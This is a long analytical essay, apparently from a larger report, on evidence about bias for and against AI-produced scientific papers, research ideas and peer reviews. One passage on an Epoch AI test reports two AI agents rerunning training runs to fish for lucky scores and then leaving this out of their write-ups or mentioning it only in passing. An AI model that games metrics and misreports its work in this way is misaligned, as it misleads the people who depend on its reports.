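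They had no statements of who used an LLM, so they estimated it from vocabulary. Their method starts from the frequencies of words in human abstracts and in LLM paraphrases of them. If P(x) is the probability of a sentence in human writing and Q(x) its probability in LLM writing, the method picks the LLM share α that makes this sum, taken over all sentences in the text, as large as possible:

Fit = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

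Sharma and colleagues counted a text as LLM-assisted if α was above 15 per cent, and as human otherwise. In the latest ICLR they studied, 3.3 per cent of papers and 26.7 per cent of reviews were above this cutoff. "Human" here means only that the method found little LLM vocabulary, so texts whose authors used an LLM and then rewrote its sentences would mostly count as human.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review |
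|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers 0.97 points less on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers who used an LLM themselves gave them only 0.59 points less. To see whether this came from differences between research areas, Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression:

Rating = β₀ + β₁ × (LLM-assisted paper) + β₂ × (LLM-assisted review) + β₃ × (both) + area

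Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. β₁ is the gap in scores between LLM-assisted and human papers when a human writes the review, and β₃ is how much that gap shifts in favour of LLM-assisted papers when the review is LLM-assisted. They estimated β₃ at 0.38 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53, so at first it looked as though LLM users favoured each other.

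Most of this favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, the extra generosity was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.058). They conclude that reviewers who use LLMs are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers benefit because more of them are weak. Reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone were even more lenient, with ratings almost always between 6 and 7 whatever the paper. Sharma and colleagues are therefore wary of a rule at ICML 2026 that matches authors and reviewers by how much LLM use they accept, since it could send more weak papers to lenient reviewers.

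β₁, the gap in human reviewers' ratings, matters more for authorship bias. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its rating as a measure of quality and compared the ratings in the remaining reviews. Among papers the set-aside reviewer rated 3 or lower, LLM-assisted papers scored about one point below human ones. Among those rated 8 or higher, the gap was close to zero. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2 per cent of the weakest group (173 of 2,768) and 2.2 per cent of the strongest (29 of 1,316).

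They describe this as human reviewers penalising weak LLM-assisted papers but not strong ones. "Penalising" suggests bias, but the data cannot distinguish a bias shared by reviewers from a real difference in quality. One review is a poor measure of quality, the same problem that Stelmakh and colleagues found in the WSDM experiment. Suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.38, as they did at WSDM and in the quality ratings at the decision-making conference. If LLM-assisted papers are really one point worse on average, then among papers that one reviewer scored equally, the LLM-assisted ones will still score about 0.62 points lower with another reviewer. If the papers are instead equally good but every reviewer unfairly takes off a point, the other reviewer's scores include the same deduction, and the gap is again 0.62.

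The larger gap among weak papers doesn't point to bias either, because unbiased reviewers could produce it. Suppose a fifth of LLM-assisted papers are hopeless, so every reviewer gives them 3 or less and they average 2. The rest are just like human papers, and any given reviewer gives 3 or less to a quarter of those. Half of the LLM-assisted papers in the weakest group, those the reviewer gives 3 or less, are then hopeless. If human papers in that group average 4 from their other reviewers, the LLM-assisted ones average 3, a gap of one point. The strongest group has no gap because it contains no hopeless papers.

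Nobody recorded the reviewers' suspicions, so it is also unclear how often they noticed the LLM text. Suspicion can lower the average for LLM-assisted papers only to the extent that reviewers suspect them more often than human papers. With the urologists' rates, the difference is 12 percentage points, so each suspicion would have to lower a paper's score by more than 8 points to produce a gap of 0.97, which is impossible when papers average about 5. Reviewers in 2024 may have found LLM text easier to spot. If they suspected 60 per cent of LLM-assisted papers and 10 per cent of the rest, a drop of about 2 points per suspected paper would be enough. Bias could therefore explain much of the gap only if reviewers were far better at detecting LLM text than the urologists were.

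A simpler explanation is that the papers are weaker. Inexperienced or hurried authors may rely more on an LLM and be less likely to edit what it writes, so detected AI text can be a sign of a weak paper without being the cause of its weakness. Reviewers might still mark such a paper down further for its AI style.

Among accepted papers, human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 6.48 and human papers 6.47. These similar averages don't show that reviewers were fair, because acceptance depends on the ratings, so papers that lost too many points, fairly or unfairly, are missing from the comparison. If reviewers did take points off for AI, the LLM-assisted papers that were accepted would have needed to be better than the human ones to earn the same scores.

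Decisions at the management journal *Organization Science* show a similar gap. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used Pangram to score the abstracts of 6,957 submissions. Newport reports in *Easy is Overrated* that editors rejected nearly 70 per cent of papers with heavy AI use before peer review, compared with 44 per cent of papers written without AI. The journal accepted 3.2 per cent of papers with high AI scores and 12 per cent of those with low scores. Editors did not see the scores, but they could have guessed from the prose which papers used AI.

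Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-heavy submissions were harder to read by standard formulas, which rely on things like word and sentence length and so give only a rough idea of how good the writing is. Newcomers to the journal and teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were among the heaviest users of AI for writing. Neither group did better in review for using it, and they may have done worse. Authors who use an LLM to avoid being marked down for poor English may therefore gain nothing, whether editors are reacting to AI authorship or to the text itself.

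The amount of AI text seems to matter mainly when it is very high. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detection program, reports that ICLR's acceptance rate was roughly the same across the 90% of papers whose abstracts had the lowest AI scores, and lower only in the top 10%. A small group of very weak papers could explain this pattern, as could reviewers who notice AI only when it is blatant, but a penalty that grew steadily with the amount of AI text could not.

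## Papers, ideas and results produced by AI

Conference records show how reviewers rated papers containing LLM text, but not how much of the research an AI did. Some developers have removed that uncertainty by having an AI carry out a whole project and then submitting the paper to ordinary blind review. The conclusions these ratings can support depend largely on who picked the papers and what the reviewers had heard about them.

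### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The best-documented case is the AI Scientist, a system that uses several LLMs to do machine learning research. It proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the code for its experiments, trying many variants in parallel and developing the most promising ones, and writes up the results as a paper. Each paper takes several hours to produce, and some take more than 15.

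*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such automation at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the limits of deep learning at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they are easier to get papers into. This one accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference.

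The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test in advance. The team gave the system the workshop's broad theme, kept the most promising output at each stage and ended up with three papers, which nobody edited. Lu and colleagues say they chose papers with an idea that suited the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the announcement by Sakana AI, the company that led the work, says the team submitted the three papers it thought were best, allowing for some variety. The team and the organisers had agreed on three to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

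One of the three papers received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45 per cent of the 43 submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The team then withdrew all three, as it had promised to do whatever the result, because researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing AI-made work.

The acceptance was never final. Sakana AI notes that the organisers skipped the meta-review, in which they would have weighed the reviews and could in theory have rejected the paper. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. But by then the organisers knew that an AI had written it, so their judgement was not blind.

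The team also reviewed the papers itself and decided that none was good enough for the main conference. In 2025 it thought that all three might be good enough for a workshop, but according to the 2026 article, only one was. One fault was that The AI Scientist credited a well-known type of neural network to a source from 2016, 19 years after its inventors described it. The article also lists more serious faults that are common in the system's work, including undeveloped ideas and incorrect implementations of the main idea. The team knew that an AI system had written the papers and had good reason to favor its own system, which makes its low opinion of them more believable.

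### How the warning could have affected ratings

Lu and colleagues told reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. This was honest, but it meant no reviewer was working under normal conditions. Without a comparison group of unwarned reviewers, the test cannot show whether the warning changed the ratings.

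The warning may have lowered the ratings of human and AI papers alike if it led the workshop's reviewers to guess where each paper came from. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, readers who had to guess where an abstract came from gave lower ratings than readers who knew. An equal drop for every paper would not have changed which ones were in the best 70 per cent, but it would make 6.33 a poor guide to the score the paper would receive elsewhere.

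Reviewers could have changed the ranking by penalising only the papers they suspected were AI-made. If they were about as good at spotting AI text as the urologists who judged abstracts, they would have suspected one or two of the three AI papers and about 15 of the 40 human ones. A suspected paper would have had only a 9 per cent chance of being AI-made, so reviewers would have had almost no good reason to mark it down. If they did so anyway, they would mostly have harmed human authors. They probably suspected fewer papers than this, because nobody asked them to guess which ones were AI-made.

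Letting reviewers opt out could have had the opposite effect. Those who most disliked AI papers could avoid them, which may have left the AI papers with more sympathetic reviewers, so it is unclear whether the arrangement helped or hurt the AI Scientist overall. Warning only a random half of the reviewers would have answered this question, but the other half would then have spent time on AI papers without agreeing to.

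### What an acceptance can show

Lu and colleagues argue that picking the papers by hand affected only the cost, because the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with others. It would have, but picking them also affected the success rate. Suppose a system writes 30 papers and three are good enough to be accepted. If its developers submit all 30, the success rate is 10%, but if they recognise the three good ones and submit only those, it is 100%. Telling good work from bad is part of research, and in this case people did some of that for the system.

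Even for the hand-picked papers, one acceptance in three submissions is too little data to estimate the true acceptance rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, so The AI Scientist's best papers could have been as good as the average submission to the workshop, or much worse.

Luck is a problem for any test of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 submissions will be accepted 88 per cent of the time. The AI Scientist's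 team avoided this by agreeing on the number of submissions beforehand and submitting nowhere else.

In May 2025 the company Intology announced that its system, Zochi, had produced a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. That is a much higher bar than a workshop, but Zochi had human help. In their text, Kirgis and colleagues limit this help to preparing the manuscript, but their table of earlier projects adds internal review and the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' criticisms. A good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, so if people helped write it, the acceptance was partly due to their work.

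The AI Scientist worked without human editing but met only a workshop's standard, while Zochi met a main conference's standard with human help. Neither result shows that an AI could meet the higher standard alone in 2025. Acceptance also doesn't always mean that reviewers favored a paper. According to Sakana AI, a track for very short papers at ICLR 2025 accepted another group's partly AI-written papers even though reviewers on average recommended rejection. The track aimed to be inclusive.

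Reviewers who see only a manuscript can also miss serious faults in how the research was done, such as problems in the code, and hiding the author's identity does not reveal them. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories studied 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114. None of the papers met every criterion that scientists had set.

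### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A much larger blind comparison looked at ideas instead of papers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and a system built on the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from.

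Human and AI proposals followed the same template, and an LLM rewrote all of them in one style. One of the experimenters checked that the rewriting had preserved the content of the human proposals. In a small trial, experts tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart and were right half the time, no better than chance. Reviewers could still have guessed authorship from the content, but the writing style gave few clues.

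The AI ideas came in two sets. The system chose the first set itself, and one of the experimenters picked the second from the system's output. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas chosen by the AI | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
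| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The clearest difference was in novelty, where both sets of AI ideas beat the human ones by a statistically significant margin. However, the human ideas were not the researchers' best. Most of them came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it near the middle of their earlier ideas.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 people to carry out randomly assigned human and AI ideas. Each participant spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which experts reviewed blind. After this work, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

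With 43 projects split about evenly, an experiment can reliably detect a final difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more steeply is therefore stronger than the evidence that the human ideas scored higher at the end.

Authorship bias probably doesn't explain the fall, because the reviewers were blind both times. The first reviewers seem to have overestimated the AI ideas. This may be partly because the system generated about 4,000 ideas per topic and kept those it ranked highest. An idea picked from thousands because it looks good will usually look better than it is. In the Bayesian model used earlier, with τ² = σ² = 1, an idea that looks three points better than average is expected to be only 1.5 points better. Each human expert submitted a single idea, so there was far less room for this kind of selection. The explanation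 works only if the LLM's rankings favored the same qualities that appealed to the human reviewers, which is plausible but unproven.

The two experiments show that a blind evaluation can be free of authorship bias and still be wrong about the work. The first experiment alone provided good evidence that experts preferred the AI's ideas, but weak evidence that the ideas were better.

### Original authors who knew the source

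Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. They asked the paper's own authors, who had spent months on the question, to grade the agents' answers as if reviewing for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation.

There were two such questions. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether an LLM's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other, from a group that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data make a certain kind of model for tabular data less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its use of the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The team stepped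 in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

| | Personality traits | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The graders gave specific reasons. The agent working on the alarm had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". Nguyen also found that the agent's alternative method was essentially one other researchers had already published, and that it worked much worse on real data than on artificial data.

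In the other paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this could be circular. The agent also picked its five main traits by hand, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten.

The graders knew that an AI had done the work, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study, so they could have been biased in several ways. There is some sign of this in the review of the personality paper, where the reviewer complains that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". The reviewer made this side comment only because it wasn't a real review. Graders might have marked down an agent that found a different but equally good answer. The core team also discloses that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into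 a runaway superintelligence.

Even so, bias is unlikely to have caused the rejections. On a six-point scale, one paper needed two more points to reach a borderline accept, and the other needed three. Most of the label effects measured so far are a fraction of a standard deviation, which is probably far too small to account for that gap. The graders also gave the agents some credit. Both thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and Nguyen praised the honesty of a paper that received the lowest possible score.

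The main criticisms did not depend on knowing the source either. A second AI reviewed each agent's drafts and could see only the finished PDF and a review form. It objected, as Nguyen did, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work. It never recommended acceptance, but it was less harsh than the human graders and mostly returned "weak reject". Bias could explain some of that difference, but so could the graders' deeper knowledge or a lenient AI. One of the agents' outside AI review tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

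A stronger test would include papers by human researchers given the same question and six days, and graders would judge all the papers without being told which were by AI. Without this comparison, the scores show that the agents' papers were poor by the standard of a top conference, but not how well a skilled person would have done in the same time.

Two papers is also a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and found mostly the same failures, but this time they did the judging themselves.

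### Measured gains and overstated write-ups

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that scores agents by a measured gain. The agents had to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the improvement with that from SDPO, a method that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes and comes from a recent paper by human researchers. Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

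Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. In its notes, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A blind reviewer with only the write-up would probably have rated this research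 too highly.

Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable behaviour. Their agents dropped ambitious claims when the evidence contradicted them and reported negative results. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch's agents had to beat a score, while Kirgis's could write a paper about what had failed. A reader cannot assume that an AI's account of its own work is honest or inflated without checking the records behind it.

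Epoch's central finding depends little on anyone's opinion of AI, because anyone would compute the same gain from the same training runs. The agents fell far short of SDPO whether their gain is put at 35 or 15 per cent. Choosing between those figures does involve judgement, because someone had to decide how to treat the slower training and which reruns to exclude, and the people who decided knew that an AI had done the work. Their reasons seem sound, but the comparison is fair only if the human method's gain would hold up under equally close inspection.

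SDPO is also a demanding standard, since it is a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and many human projects would fall short of it. The 15 per cent compares an agent's attempt with a human success, so it does not mean the agent is 15 per cent as good as a typical researcher.

The other tests mix facts with opinions. Anyone can check that Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran their experiments without human help, left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the page limit, which alone would have ruled out both papers at NeurIPS. Concluding from a few failed signals that something is impossible in general is a logical error, whoever makes it. Whether a paper is original or important enough for a conference is a matter of expert opinion, and so is acceptance by the workshop or ACL.

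Lu and colleagues used scores from an AI reviewer to support their claim that the AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying models improve. This reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. In the NeurIPS experiment, a second human committee accepted 17 per cent of the papers that the first had rejected.

Measurement can replace opinion only where researchers agree beforehand on what to measure. Researchers can score a training method, and a computer can check a formal proof, but neither result shows whether the question was worth asking. People still have to read the work to judge that, and they will often know or suspect who or what produced it.

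## Peer reviews written by AI

LLMs also review papers, so authors must decide whether an AI's criticism is worth acting on, and editors must decide how much weight to give it. Researchers have compared AI reviews with human ones, both with and without labels showing which were which, and the AI reviews have mostly done well either way. Many scientists still do not want an AI to judge papers in their place.

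### Blind comparisons

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI reviews. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at the Harvard institute that King directs. The service pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before journal submission, and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Between 2019 and 2026 it collected 134 reviews of 124 submissions. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the quality of their review as high or very high, so these experts should be harder to beat than the unpaid reviewers most journals rely on.

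King and Worthington had the LLM Claude Opus 4.8 review every paper twice. The first time it had the same instructions as the experts and no tools. The second time it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

The main judge was another LLM, GPT-5.5, made by a different company. It compared the human and AI reviews of each paper without source labels, first overall and then in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs each.

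| Judge | What the judge saw | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The two reviews | AI review in 132 pairs, human review in none, 2 undecided |
| GPT-5.5 | The two reviews and the manuscript | AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, human review in none |
| Three former editors | The two reviews | AI review in 26 of 30 judgements |

The first and last rows come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), and the middle row comes from Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). One of King and Worthington's figures seems to show 134 wins out of 134. They do not explain this, but the difference is too small to matter.

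AI judges sometimes prefer AI prose, so GPT-5.5 might have been favoring Claude's style. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and compared them again. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews stayed ahead, both in this test and among reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have preferred what the AI reviews said, but the test cannot show that this preference was correct. If the two LLMs have learned to value the same kinds of criticism, an expert who makes other kinds will lose the comparison however the review is worded.

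For that reason, the editors' judgements are important despite their small number. Turner reports that the editors did not know one review in each pair came from an AI, so they had no reason to look for signs of one, unlike the readers whom Akpinar and colleagues asked to guess. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons (87 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 69 to 96 per cent). The true uncertainty is larger because all 30 judgements came from three editors. The editors clearly favoured the AI reviews, though perhaps not as consistently as GPT-5.5 did.

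However, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could usually judge only whether a review seemed thorough and helpful, not whether its criticisms were true. King and Worthington partly addressed this by auditing the human reviews and the AI reviews written without tools. AI claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5 per cent), and human claims in 152 of 956 (15.9 per cent). A claim counted as wrong only if something in the manuscript contradicted it, so the audit would catch misreadings of the paper but not demands that specialists would consider pointless.

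*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other researchers' objections that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM drew up the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The objection about the areas does not apply to the overall preferences. The one about specialists is more serious, because a specialist might reject criticisms that impress an editor from another field.

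King and Worthington also describe two recent comparisons whose results seem to conflict. In one, by Zancanaro and others, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews AI had written. They rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. In the other, Rajakumar and others looked at 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

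Both results could be right, because a review can please an editor and still cover less ground. The way researchers count criticisms also matters. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR. Its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, and covered more of the weaknesses that other reviewers had found. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 covered about as many of those weaknesses as a human reviewer did.

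### Specialists who knew the source

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited specialists, which the Harvard comparison may have lacked. They collected the official human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and had three LLMs review the same manuscripts with access to supplementary files and code. They then split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating. A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and, unless they thought it too minor to keep, judged whether it had enough evidence behind it.

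| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human, 60.0 per cent against 48.2, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). But the rating sheet labelled the AI reviewers "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3", and included a question about which AI-generated reviews matched the best human one. The AI criticisms were also formatted differently, with separate parts for the main point and the evidence, while human criticisms appeared as ordinary paragraphs.

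Because all the labels were true, the gap of about 12 points combines the effect of the text with the effect of the label. If the scientists gave lower ratings to criticisms labeled as AI, GPT-5.2's criticisms were even better than their ratings suggest. But the scientists might have favored AI, since they volunteered to spend hours on AI reviews, and in that case the criticisms were worse than their ratings suggest. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but any penalty for disclosing AI authorship was too small to cancel GPT-5.2's advantage.

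The rules of the comparison probably helped the AI reviewers more than the labels hurt them. Each AI could make at most five criticisms and was told to include only significant ones. This should raise the AI reviewers' percentage of good criticisms, because human reviewers had no such limit and often listed small points too, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for AI. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 times to those from GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many good criticisms from the top-rated human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

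This also helps to explain a result that looks like bias against AI. Asked about whole reviews, the scientists said that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human only 48.6 per cent of the time, and that the other two LLMs did so about 31 per cent of the time. The scientists could reasonably prefer a longer review with twice as many good points, even if a smaller share of its points were good, though they might also have been reluctant to rank an AI above a colleague.

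The study's findings on correctness seem to contradict King and Worthington, who found far fewer errors in AI reviews than in human ones. Much of the conflict disappears if the AI reviewers are compared with typical human reviewers instead of the best. The top-rated and lowest-rated humans average about 86 per cent, close to the AI figures. The rest of the conflict may exist because Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, or because the scientists had a stricter standard and had to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had even slight doubts. Knowing that an AI had written a criticism could also have made them check it more carefully.

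The scientists complained most often that an AI reviewer did not know what was normal in the field, a fault that a non-specialist could miss. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out analysis details that researchers at the CERN laboratory routinely keep internal. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction. The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for statistical rigour and for reading the submitted code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

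### Marked AI reviews at a conference

AAAI tested labelled reviews on a much larger scale. For its 2026 meeting, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly marked AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Authors and programme committee members could rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

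The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. They led by most on finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three, which were dwelling on minor issues (0.38), containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and making wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not.

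Different people rated the two kinds of review, however:

| Responses about | Authors | Reviewers | Senior committee members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviews | 575 | 1,305 | 129 | 2,009 |
| Human reviews | 2,500 | 879 | 446 | 3,825 |

Authors gave 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 per cent of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than other raters do, this imbalance alone would make the AI reviews look better. For example, if authors gave every review a 0 and everyone else gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average more than a third of a point higher, although nobody preferred them. The imbalance cannot fully explain the result, because the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members.

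Authors may also have preferred the AI reviews because only the human ones came with a score that could count against their paper. Authors whose papers were accepted found the AI reviews more thorough too, so resentment about rejection is not the only cause. There was only about one author response on an AI review for every 40 papers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond.

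Unlike in a blind test, the AI reviews in the AAAI survey were labeled, and they also differed from the human ones in length, in having no score and in who rated them. But the survey has one advantage over the Harvard editors' test. Authors know their own papers and can tell whether a criticism is accurate, so by the Bayesian benchmark they should need the label least.

Respondents liked the AI reviews, but only 13.8 per cent of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 per cent said it had not. Those who were not swayed may have discounted the advice because it came from an AI, or held on to their own opinions, as the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study did. They may also have had good reasons, since the most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.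 Many respondents objected on principle that AI undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

### Attitudes to AI assistance

In 2026 ICML, another machine learning conference, tested how limited help from an LLM affects human reviewers. It randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their prose, but not to evaluate papers or draft reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference between the policies in scores, acceptance rates or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer, and the area chairs who supervise reviewers rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

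Because not everyone followed the policies, those figures understate the effect of using an LLM. In a later survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using one, compared with 91.5 per cent under the permissive policy. If the whole difference in quality came from the extra 69 per cent of reviewers who used an LLM, the effect on each user's review was about 0.12 points, which is still very small.

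When the conference asked for preferences, authors required a ban on LLM use in reviewing for 29.4 per cent of papers, which committed them to being willing to review without an LLM themselves. Among reviewers, 16.2 per cent preferred the ban and half were happy with either policy. In the survey, most respondents supported using LLMs for tasks such as polishing a review but were more cautious about letting them assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

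Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which an AI suggested improvements to reviewers. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their text. Evaluators who did not know which reviews the AI had helped with found those reviews more informative. But Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of the paper. The same tool could therefore do well in a blind evaluation and still meet resistance from people who knew it was an AI.

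### How both findings can be true

Readers can rate an AI review lower because of its label and still rate it above human reviews if they like the text enough. The good ratings at AAAI are therefore compatible with a disclosure penalty, and the blind results from Harvard cannot show whether such a penalty exists.

Much of the distrust also concerns who is responsible for a decision and what a review adds to a panel, rather than the quality of individual reviews. An author may find an AI's criticism useful and still want a person to be responsible for rejecting the paper. A good review can also add little to a panel if it repeats the others. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, about 21 per cent of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3 per cent of pairs from two humans. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because two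 identical reviews would match in 25 per cent of pairs if each made four points, but in only 11 per cent if each made nine. The AI reviewers were still much more alike than the humans were. An editor who preferred every AI review to every human one could therefore still have good reason not to want three AI reviews of the same paper.

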